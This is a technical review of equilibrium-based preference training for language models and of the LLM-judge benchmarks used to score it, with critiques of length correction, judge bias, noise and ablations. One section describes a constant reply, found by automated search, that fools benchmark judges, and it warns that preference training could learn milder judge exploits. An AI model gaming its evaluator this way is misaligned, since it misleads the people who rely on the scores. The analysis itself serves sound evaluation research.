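Neither account names a released model whose developer trained it towards a preference equilibrium, and no such report from 2025 or 2026 was found. This is weak evidence about what developers do privately, because the leading ones publish few details of their training. An equilibrium objective could also be hard to recognise in a short description. For example, DNO-Prct could reasonably be described as iterative DPO with a language model as judge.

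## How gains are measured and where the measures mislead

In theory, the duality gap measures success. It is zero when no opponent beats the policy more than half the time. Nobody can calculate it outside small games, and even a useful lower bound requires a strong opponent. Researchers could train one by freezing the policy and rewarding a second model for beating it, but that could take as much compute as training the policy did.

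Most experiments instead report a win rate against one fixed baseline. In the earlier example with three groups of people, suppose the baseline always gives y3. A policy that always gives y1 beats it 69% of the time, while the equilibrium policy beats it only 50% of the time. The first policy would rank far higher on this benchmark, even though y2 beats it 62% of the time and nothing beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. The best reply to a baseline gets the highest score against it, so a large gain on a benchmark doesn't show that training has approached an equilibrium.

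### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

In AlpacaEval 2.0, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to the same 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two responses in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

Longer responses raise the win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

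Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

P(win) = σ( a + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + c γ_x )

Here ΔL is how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. γ_x, estimated in a single fit across the whole leaderboard, describes how difficult prompt x is for the baseline. The other coefficients, a, φ and c, are specific to the model being tested. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The length-controlled (LC) win rate is the average of the predictions with ΔL set to zero for every prompt.

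For example, suppose a model wins 60% of the time on prompts where its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the length coefficient φ is 0.6. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46. Subtracting the length term leaves log-odds of −0.05, which is a win rate of 49%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. Other models still gained from verbosity. Claude 2.1's length-controlled (LC) win rate rose from 18.2% when concise to 30.3% when verbose. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's LC win rate between 23% and 29%.

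The regression estimates the effect of length from prompts where a model's responses are relatively long or short. If nearly all of them are much longer than the baseline's, the corrected rate describes a case that is rare in the data. Tsai and colleagues trained a Mistral model whose responses grew to 7,506 characters on average, more than five times their starting length, and they acknowledge that they did not validate the correction for responses that long. The correction also treats length purely as bias, so if a model wins because it adds a useful example, the regression may remove some of the credit.

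### Other measures

Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and scores each response on its own, so it can't reveal a cycle in preferences. This makes it poorly suited to testing what distinguishes equilibrium methods from RLHF.

In their 2024 form, all three benchmarks rely on GPT-4 models from 2023. Papers from 2026 on equilibrium methods still report AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, but beating a model from 2023 no longer shows that a system is competitive. Some researchers also change the judge or the baseline, so their scores can't be compared with the public leaderboard. Tsai and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o for both.

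Head-to-head tables compare the trained models directly. Liu and colleagues, for instance, compared both the best and the last checkpoints of runs lasting up to 42 rounds. These tables can show differences that a common baseline hides. Two summarisation models trained by Munos and colleagues did almost equally well against the supervised model, but one clearly beat the other when they were compared directly. The tables also give a lower bound on the duality gap. For example, a model whose lowest win rate is 45% has a gap of at least 0.10. But any bias in the judge affects the results, and in some papers the judge is the same oracle that supplied the training verdicts.

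A fourth approach plots win rates, as judged by a held-out "golden" preference model, against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Tang and colleagues adapted it from Gao and colleagues (2023) to compare online and offline training. Performance rises and then falls along these curves, so which of two methods ranks higher can depend on when each run stops. A single score per method would hide this. The approach doesn't depend on a baseline that becomes outdated, but it treats the golden model's preferences as the truth, and that model may also have errors that a policy could exploit.

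### How closely judges follow human votes

AlpacaEval ranks models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for the improvement was modest (p = 0.07). *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard's rankings and human rankings on hard prompts.

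These figures make the judges look more reliable than they are. Win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard ranged from about 2% to 50%, and a judge can rank models correctly across such a wide range without being able to rank two training methods that differ by a few points.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested newer judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with a human vote. The comparisons involved nine systems, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

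| Judge | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.78 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.22 | 15 |

The larger Claude models followed the voters less closely than the small one, so a more capable judge is not necessarily a better substitute for human voters, though it may still be correct more often. Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces a judge's noise but not its bias. On 16 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the human choice, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

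Every judge had low agreement with the human voters on single comparisons, but this is partly due to the voters, since each comparison had only one vote. Han and Kim also describe an analysis by Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

In July, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, an automatic alternative for models that do not yet have enough votes. It uses a reward model trained on millions of human comparisons, and Arena reports that this model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Its lead probably comes from training on votes from the same site, which suggests that training on the relevant voters'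 preferences matters more for predicting votes than being able to represent a cycle.

### A constant reply that beats GPT-4 Turbo

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge could be fooled by a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. A reply crafted to confuse the judge won far more often, and the researchers improved it by automated search without using the benchmarks' prompts.

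| Benchmark | Best verified model, October 2024 | Constant reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, LC win rate | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

The raw AlpacaEval win rate was 76.9%, so the length correction helped the attack, because the reply was short.

This result doesn't show that any trained model has learned such a trick. The attack also targeted a judge from 2023, and newer judges may resist it. But preference training searches for outputs the oracle prefers, so it could find milder versions of the same weakness without anyone intending it.

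The attack also shows that a small duality gap is only as valuable as the oracle that defines it. If the AlpacaEval judge is the oracle, the constant reply beats GPT-4 Turbo 77% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo's duality gap is at least 0.54. An equilibrium policy for this judge would have to win at least half the time against the constant reply, possibly by giving a similar one.

### Judges that favour related models

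A subtler problem, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage, arises when the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

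The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. Suppose a student wins 62% of the time when its teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. Its average is 50%, so the excess is 12 percentage points, or 24% of the average. If the other student's result is the same, the leakage score is 24%, although the excess is only 12 points of win rate.

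For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when models from the same series replaced the teachers as judges, and to 2.8% when older models from the same families did. These figures come from a single pair of teachers. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was about zero even when the teachers judged. The score compares the judges only with each other, not with people, so a score near zero could mean that neither judge was biased or that both favored the same style.

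Style explains much of the effect. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

How much this matters for preference training depends on what the judge contributed. When the teachers labelled pairs for DPO but did not write the responses, the leakage score was 5.2%. DNO-Prct falls between the two cases, because its teacher both rates the responses and supplies gold ones. In the version by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, rated all the candidates, served as one of the two opponents and judged the final results. Its responses won in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs in each round. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured gain may be resemblance to GPT-4o.

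Language-model judges can also favour their own writing. Arena (2026) reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. But the bias varies by judge. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favoured systems from their own developer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite.

### Position and the choice of baseline

Many verdicts depend on which response comes first. In Han and Kim's study, between 11% and 22% of verdicts changed when the order was reversed. Random ordering prevents this from favouring either model on average, but it pulls win rates towards 50%. If a fifth of verdicts depend only on position, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%. Judging each pair in both orders identifies the inconsistent verdicts but doubles the number of judgements.

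Length bias also varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of four judges, the exception being Skywork. A length correction fitted to one judge's verdicts therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

Judges' preferences can also be non-transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. In four selected groups of three models, its preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were similar in quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%.

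Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as a judge contained no cycles among the 20 models, but the rankings still depended on the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the baseline. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

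Some of this instability comes from sampling error, which would reorder closely matched models between rankings even if the judge were perfectly transitive. The difference between 68% and 72% is only about one and a half standard errors if the errors in the three comparisons are independent.

Much of the non-transitivity on single prompts also seems to be indecision. Xu and colleagues found more of it where verdicts depended on the position of the responses, but some remained where they did not. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between a judge's non-transitivity and its inconsistency when the order changed. In most cases, the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still preferred one of A and C, which is not a cycle. Some of the structure that equilibrium methods fit when they train on such judges may therefore be an artefact of position rather than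 a real preference.

To reduce dependence on one baseline, Xu and colleagues compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With length control, this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Bradley–Terry worked reasonably well here because the averaged preferences were almost transitive.

### How large a gap could be noise

Even an unbiased judge sees only a sample of prompts. If each verdict is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is

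√( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 805, this is 1.76 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. (It is somewhat smaller when the judge gives probabilities.)

Comparing two models' scores involves two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.76, or about 2.5 points, and two equally good models will differ by more than 4.9 points about one time in twenty. The errors are usually correlated, because both models answer the same prompts. A correlation of 0.3 between their results lowers the threshold to 4.1 points. Analysing the difference prompt by prompt gives the actual figure, but few papers do this. Comparing the two models' answers directly is more efficient, since a win rate outside 46.5–53.5% is then enough to distinguish them by the same one-in-twenty standard.

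The smaller benchmarks are noisier. On Arena-Hard, two independent scores near 50% must differ by 6.2 points for the difference to be statistically significant. On MT-Bench, the threshold is about 0.6 points if scores have a standard deviation of 2 across questions. The 0.22-point difference between DNO-Prct and its shuffled version on MT-Bench is well below that threshold.

The standard error that AlpacaEval reports for length-controlled win rates measures only how well the regression fits, not the uncertainty from sampling prompts. It was at most 0.26 points in the evaluations by Tsai and colleagues, so anyone who treats it as an ordinary standard error will find almost every difference significant.

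These calculations concern one trained model, but a claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs. The random seed affects the order of the data and the responses the policy samples. In an iterative method, those responses become the next round's training data, so small early differences can grow. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the threshold for comparing one run of each method rises from 4.9 to 6.4 points. This extra uncertainty shrinks with more training runs but not with more test prompts.

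The run-to-run variation of most equilibrium methods is unknown because their developers usually report one run per setting. Results from Tsai and colleagues hint at how large it might be. Three versions of nearly the same DNO-Prct recipe, run with somewhat different code and settings, ended with LC win rates of 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. Changing the learning rate alone moved the win rate against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, so a worse method can easily beat a better one if it is tuned more.

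Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test prompts also inflates the reported result. If five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about two points too high on average. The bias is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they will be on shared prompts, but it still favours the method with more checkpoints to choose from.

### What a convincing comparison needs

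A good comparison would control for most of these problems at once:

- Every method starts from the same model and has the same prompts, number of oracle calls, computation and tuning effort. To isolate the equilibrium objective, the comparison has to be with iterative DPO or online RLHF using the same oracle. Tsai and colleagues also suggest training offline DPO on the pairs from DNO-Prct's first round, with an equal number of updates, to see whether further rounds of sampling add anything. Their own SPPO and online DPO baselines ended below the starting model after a minimal search over learning rates, and they rightly draw no conclusions from them.
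- The final judge comes from a different developer than the training oracle and any gold responses, and researchers have checked it against human votes on similarly close comparisons. A second judge is useful but not sufficient. In Han and Kim's study, the two judges closest to the voters shared the same wrong conclusion about one pair of systems.
- The responses have similar lengths, or the analysis compares those that do. A regression is a weaker substitute, especially when one method writes several times as much as another.
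- Each method has several complete training runs, with the spread reported, and researchers choose checkpoints and settings on prompts that they don't use for the final test.
- Tests of accuracy, reasoning and instruction following accompany the preference results. The Stackelberg follower of Pásztor and colleagues, for example, improved greatly on AlpacaEval while becoming worse at obeying explicit instructions.
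- If the claim is about equilibrium, someone trains an opponent specifically to beat the final policy. A table of wins over older methods can't replace this.
- People compare the final models without knowing which is which. Detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% with 80% power takes about 800 independent comparisons, which is affordable for a final test even if it is too expensive during training. Human raters can also reward style over accuracy, so their votes don't replace the capability tests.

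## What the reported experiments show

Most published tests of equilibrium methods date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers trained small open models and scored them with GPT-4 judges. The scores are now outdated, but the comparisons are still useful because some of them keep the data and the oracle fixed and change only the loss.

### Nash-MD on summarisation

In the Nash-MD summarisation experiment, the researchers trained models with the reference policy's share of the opponent ranging from zero (plain self-play) to 100% (a fixed opponent). They also trained an ordinary RLHF model. PaLM 2 Large then compared every pair of models.

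| Reference policy's share of the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The 12.5% version also beat every other model in the tournament, scoring 53% in its closest match. A policy near equilibrium should do that, although thirteen models are a small sample of the possible opponents.

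The differences among the better versions are probably noise. The theory doesn't predict a dip at 25% between two stronger settings, and picking the best of six mixtures tends to overstate how good that mixture is. Plain self-play is also an equilibrium method, and it narrowly lost to RLHF. The RLHF model learned from a reward model while the others learned from a preference model, so the comparison partly tests which of those two models was better. The researchers meant the experiments only to illustrate the approach, and the results do that without showing that it is superior.

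### DNO's 33%

Rosset and colleagues report large gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 from training Orca-2.5 with DNO. The length-controlled (LC) win rate rose from 10.76% to 33.05%, and the raw win rate rose from 6.99% to 34.38%. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 7% to 33% "even after controlling for response length", but this compares the starting model's raw rate with the final model's LC rate.

The six-round run used about 600,000 prompts, each with a GPT-4 Turbo answer. After the first round, the length-controlled (LC) win rate fell to 8.96%, while the average response grew from 1,174 to 2,795 characters. The LC win rate then rose to 32.06% by the fifth round. The MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97 over the whole run. Two more passes of ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the starting model's LC win rate to 15.90%, so nearly a quarter of the gain was possible without preference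 training.

The smaller three-round run on UltraFeedback has better baselines. DNO-Prct ended with an LC win rate of 22.59%, about three points above offline DPO, but that gap is within the margin of error for two models on 805 prompts. Before the length correction, the gap was almost seven points. DNO-Prct is itself a kind of iterative DPO, so the run can't show whether an equilibrium method beats iterative DPO.

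The training also made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 63.5% to 57.2% after one round and to 54.2% after three. Rosset and colleagues had expected no decline on their reasoning tests. The average over six of them rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, because gains on the science questions of ARC and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, outweighed the loss in mathematics.

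### SPPO and INPO against iterative DPO

Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 with SPPO for three rounds, using UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM, a small judge model. They then repeated the run with the DPO and IPO losses, keeping the same prompts, judge and method for choosing settings. SPPO raised the model's LC win rate in every round, from 17.1% at the start to 28.5%. Iterative DPO peaked at 24.2% in the second round and ended at 22.3%, while iterative IPO ended at 20.1%.

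SPPO's lead over iterative DPO was therefore 6.2 points at the end, or 4.3 if each method keeps its best round. But the company Snorkel had already released an iterative DPO model, trained from the same starting point with the same prompts and oracle, that scored 26.4%. The two teams' iterative DPO results differed by 4.1 points, about twice SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3% and Snorkel's model 20.7%, a gap of about one standard error.

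Iterative IPO also approximates a game update, yet it did worst of the three on AlpacaEval, which makes it harder to credit the equilibrium objective for SPPO's results there. When PairRM judged the models against one another, SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in every round, and IPO beat SPPO in the last. The equilibrium losses did better under PairRM, whose preferences they were trained on, but AlpacaEval's judge ranked the methods differently. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses. Its responses grew from 1,676 to 2,760 characters, while SPPO's reached only 2,163.

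SPPO's best result may be a less-noticed one on GSM8K, where accuracy was 41.9% at the start and 42.7% after three rounds. With iterative DPO it fell to 32.3%, and Snorkel's model scored 36.8%. A plausible reason is that SPPO sets a separate target for each response's probability, whereas DPO and IPO only widen the gap between the two responses in a pair. That would be a real advantage, but it comes from the form of the loss, which one could also use with an ordinary reward.

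Wu and colleagues found that estimating each response's win rate from two samples instead of five barely changed the final length-controlled (LC) win rate (28.3% instead of 28.5%), but lowered the raw win rate from 31.0% to 28.2%. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose LC win rate rose from 22.9% to 38.8%, but they ran no iterative DPO baseline on that model.

INPO has the largest reported margin. Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised version of Llama 3 8B, which scored 16.0%, and trained it for three rounds. For each prompt they sampled eight responses and paired the best with the worst. Their July 2024 paper reports an LC rate of 41.5%, and Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6% from the version published in 2025. The experiment is informative because Zhang and colleagues ran both INPO and iterative DPO with two oracles, a pairwise preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model.

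Every row below covers three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as the benchmark judge.

| Loss | Starting model | Oracle | Final LC win rate | Iterative DPO | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM | 28.5% | 22.3% | +6.2 |
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM | 28.5% | 26.4% (Snorkel) | +2.1 |
| Iterative IPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM | 20.1% | 22.3% | −2.2 |
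| INPO | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Reward model | 37.5% | 28.3% | +9.2 |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Pairwise model | 41.5% | 28.5% | +13.0 |

Rankings from a reward model can't form a cycle, yet INPO still beat iterative DPO by 9.2 points with a reward model as the oracle, about 70% of its lead with the pairwise model. Most of INPO's advantage therefore has nothing to do with cyclic preferences. Cyclic preferences might explain the other 3.8 points, but that figure is a difference between two differences and includes noise from four separate training runs. The Arena-Hard results don't support this explanation, since INPO's lead there was larger with the reward model (9.8 points) than with the pairwise model (7.7 points).

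The penalty for diverging from the reference policy explains some of INPO's score. Without it, INPO reached 37.5% with the pairwise oracle, still nine points above iterative DPO. Tuning could explain some of the rest, since INPO's score dropped sharply with a larger step size in the DENPO experiment.

INPO and iterative DPO scored almost the same outside the judged benchmarks. INPO averaged 59.1% across six academic tests and iterative DPO averaged 58.7%, while on GSM8K iterative DPO scored 82.0% and INPO 81.3%. INPO's responses averaged 3,130 characters on AlpacaEval. The main comparison doesn't include response lengths for iterative DPO, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13-point gap depends on the length correction.

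### Running for longer

Three rounds are too few to show much about convergence. In the first version of COMAL, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on UltraFeedback for up to 42 rounds. COMAL won more than half of its comparisons with DPO, iterative IPO and INPO.

The practical version of COMAL uses INPO to solve each regularised game and then moves the reference policy, so comparing the two methods mainly tests the effect of that last step. In theory, moving the reference removes the bias that regularisation introduces into the equilibrium. It also lets the policy move further from its starting point, which alone could raise the win rate if the penalty is imperfectly tuned. Separating these two effects would require giving INPO a weaker penalty until its policy moved equally far. The experiment also compares update rules within the equilibrium family more than it compares that family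 with iterative DPO, and results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model are limited evidence for either comparison.

### DNO again, on two other models

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent reimplementation of DNO-Prct, using runs from the second half of 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator and the judge. The evaluation compared the models' responses to AlpacaEval's prompts with those of GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613.

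| Model | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4-0613 | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
| DNO-Prct, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| DNO-Prct, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 55.2% | 1,873 |
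| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 23.3% | 1,465 |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 23.1% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 1,464 |

The recipe also works on models other than the one its inventors used, at least as measured by the judge's preferences. This is the paper's most valuable result, since results from a single team using a proprietary annotator are easy to doubt.

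DNO-Prct's lead over offline DPO depends on the opponent. For Llama, the final LC lead was 8.3 points against GPT-4o but only 3.8 against GPT-4-0613, and offline DPO scored higher than DNO-Prct's first two rounds against GPT-4-0613. The training data also differed. Offline DPO used UltraFeedback's original responses, many from 2023 models, with GPT-4's older ratings, while DNO-Prct used fresh samples, a newer annotator and GPT-4o's own answers, so at least three things changed at once.

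The 8-billion-parameter model scored above the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family on every reported win rate. This is less impressive than it may seem because GPT-4o was the judge, and only the smaller model had been trained on GPT-4o's preferences. On GPT-4o's training rubric, the smaller model's responses scored 0.26 points above the gold responses by the third round, on a scale of 0 to 6. On AlpacaEval, the final model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one.

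Both models' responses grew longer in every round. Llama's final median was 2,796 characters, well below the average, because about 5% of responses reached or nearly reached the generation limit. Mistral's responses grew much more. Imitating the teacher is unlikely to have caused this, since GPT-4o's answers in that run averaged only 1,148 to 1,446 characters. The annotator had no explicit length control, and the DPO loss is known to encourage longer outputs.

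Replacing GPT-4o as annotator with a larger open model kept much of the gain. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the annotator, the 8B model reached 40.1% LC against GPT-4o, which was 62% of the original improvement. With Mistral Large, Mistral 7B kept 82% of its improvement. Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama run kept only 45% of its gain, while the Mistral run matched the run annotated by GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs, so the results cover only the rating step. GPT-4o was still the judge. Llama's smaller gain could mean that the 70B model rates less accurately, or that the judge favors models trained on GPT-4o's ratings.

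A full run made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half for gold responses and half for ratings, and took 35 to 45 hours. Generation and training used four A100 GPUs for 27 to 36 of those hours, or roughly 110 to 145 GPU-hours, so a university group could do such a run.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time, using Llama and a separate configuration with its own reference run.

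| Variant | LC against GPT-4o | Raw against GPT-4o | LC against GPT-4-0613 | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 69.5% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 55.4% | 2,648 |
| Gold response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 50.3% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the gold response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 60.2% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 2,489 |

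Every part of the procedure seems to matter in the length-controlled (LC) columns, but almost none does in the raw column, where the full procedure is level with three of the four variants and only three points above the fourth. The judge did not prefer the full procedure's responses, and their advantage appears after the length correction. Here the correction unexpectedly raises the score of the wordiest model and lowers the scores of the others.

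One possible reason is that a few responses run on far too long and lose badly. The regression would then show extra length hurting this model, and adjusting for the "length effect" would remove part of the penalty for those failures. Until someone compares responses of similar length, the 6-to-9-point drops are weak evidence about which parts to keep.

The variant in the last row started from a supervised checkpoint, so the right comparison is with a run from the same checkpoint that included the old pairs. The variant without the old pairs scored 9.9 LC points and 3.5 raw points lower than that run.

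The ranking of the pair rules has some independent support. In both this study and the original, always treating the teacher's answer as the winner did worst on LC win rate, accepting only the teacher's genuine wins did better, and letting the student win did best. But Rosset and colleagues found a gap of only one LC point between the last two.

The number of samples and the rating margin made little difference. Sampling 1, 3, 5 or 7 responses per prompt gave LC rates of 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%, although the number of training pairs rose from 6,733 to almost 69,000. Raising the minimum margin from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, and the LC rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The margin runs used a different pipeline, so their results should be compared only with each other. The original evidence for filtering by margin was also weak. Rosset and colleagues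 ran one pass of offline DPO with and without a filter and got raw win rates of 11.6% and 9.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

With only one sample per prompt, every new training pair compared the model's response with GPT-4o's, never with another of its own. A game update needs the current policy as the opponent, yet this run scored as well as the five-sample version without it. The run without GPT-4o's gold responses compared the model's samples only with one another, and it scored seven LC points lower. If the LC figures are right, most of the benefit came from training against GPT-4o's responses rather than from self-play.

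#### The missing gold responses and offline DPO

Without the teacher's gold responses, DNO-Prct scored 36.97% LC against GPT-4o, and offline DPO scored 37.02%. The similar scores could mean that three rounds of fresh sampling add nothing without those responses, but they don't establish it.

The match is suggestive, but the comparison was not controlled. The two runs used different responses and different raters, and one made three passes over a fixed dataset while the other made a single pass over new pairs in each of three rounds. Each configuration was also trained only once. Against the other opponent, GPT-4-0613, the results did not match. Offline DPO was 11 points ahead on LC win rate, while DNO-Prct without gold responses was 12 points ahead on raw win rate. The models agree on only one of the four win rates, so the match does not show that they are equivalent.

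Besides the matched test on first-round pairs described earlier, an offline run with the same training budget as the ablations would show whether the budget explains the match.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues examined AI feedback pipelines that used a weaker model to write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning than to give the feedback. Sharma and colleagues traced much of the improvement credited to AI feedback to this mismatch. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers did better than these pipelines. On this account, preference training was largely making up for poor demonstrations.

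Simple copying could also explain DNO-Prct's gain, and Rosset and colleagues ran a partial control. They fine-tuned Orca-2.5 for four passes on preferred answers that all came from GPT-4 Turbo. Its LC win rate rose only from 10.8% to 11.6%, compared with 22.6% for DNO-Prct. Simple copying therefore doesn't account for DNO-Prct's gain, though the test conditions were unfavorable to copying. The learning rate was a tenth of the one in most of their preference runs, and Orca-2.5 had already learned from a large set of demonstrations.

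The reimplementation has no such control. Its supervised baseline learned from UltraFeedback's top-rated responses, many of which were probably worse than what Llama 3.1 could already write. Ten training passes over these responses lowered the model's LC rate from 31.7% to 24.0%.

SPPO and INPO show that a GPT-4 teacher isn't necessary, since neither used GPT-4 answers or ratings in its training loop. Both still train the model on an oracle's preferences. When Wu and colleagues had PairRM, SPPO's oracle, pick the best of 16 responses from the original Mistral model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. Filtering the original model's responses, without further training, therefore achieved nearly half of SPPO's eventual gain.

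### Length, resampling and the game

Length accounts for some of the raw gains and perhaps some of the length-controlled (LC) ones, but not all of them. The best evidence is SPPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose LC win rate rose by 16 points while its responses grew by only 9%, from 1,899 to 2,066 characters. The Mistral run of Tsai and colleagues is at the other extreme, and it is unknown how much of its improvement would remain at equal length.

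The first round of the SPPO experiment helps show the effect of resampling. All three losses began with responses from the same starting model and produced nearly identical results: 24.8% for SPPO and 23.8% for both DPO and IPO, up from 17.1%. More than half of SPPO's total gain came from this one round of training on the model's own judged responses, and the choice of loss hardly affected it. In later rounds, SPPO kept improving while DPO and IPO declined.

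The gap between an equilibrium loss and iterative DPO with the same oracle is the improvement left to attribute to the game objective. Iterative DPO achieved 45% of SPPO's gain in the run by Wu and colleagues, and Snorkel's version of iterative DPO achieved 81%. With the pairwise oracle of Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO achieved 49% of INPO's gain. The equilibrium losses therefore added between a fifth and a little over half of the total improvement, but that range also includes the effects of tuning, numerical behavior, and luck. Iterative IPO, whose connection to the equilibrium objective is as strong as SPPO's, ended below iterative DPO.

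SimPO's result also makes it harder to credit the equilibrium objective for high scores on this benchmark, because SimPO passed 40% without one. SimPO is an offline contrastive loss that, like DPO, assumes one score per response. Tsai and colleagues report that its developers, Meng and colleagues, used it in 2024 to bring Llama 3 8B Instruct to 44.7% LC on the public leaderboard. SPPO reached 38.8% from the same starting model, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.4%. The two projects may have had different oracles and tuning budgets, so these scores don't show that SimPO is the better method. They also don't show whether resampling helped, because an offline method's fixed dataset can still consist of responses from the starting model, which would amount to one round of fresh sampling.
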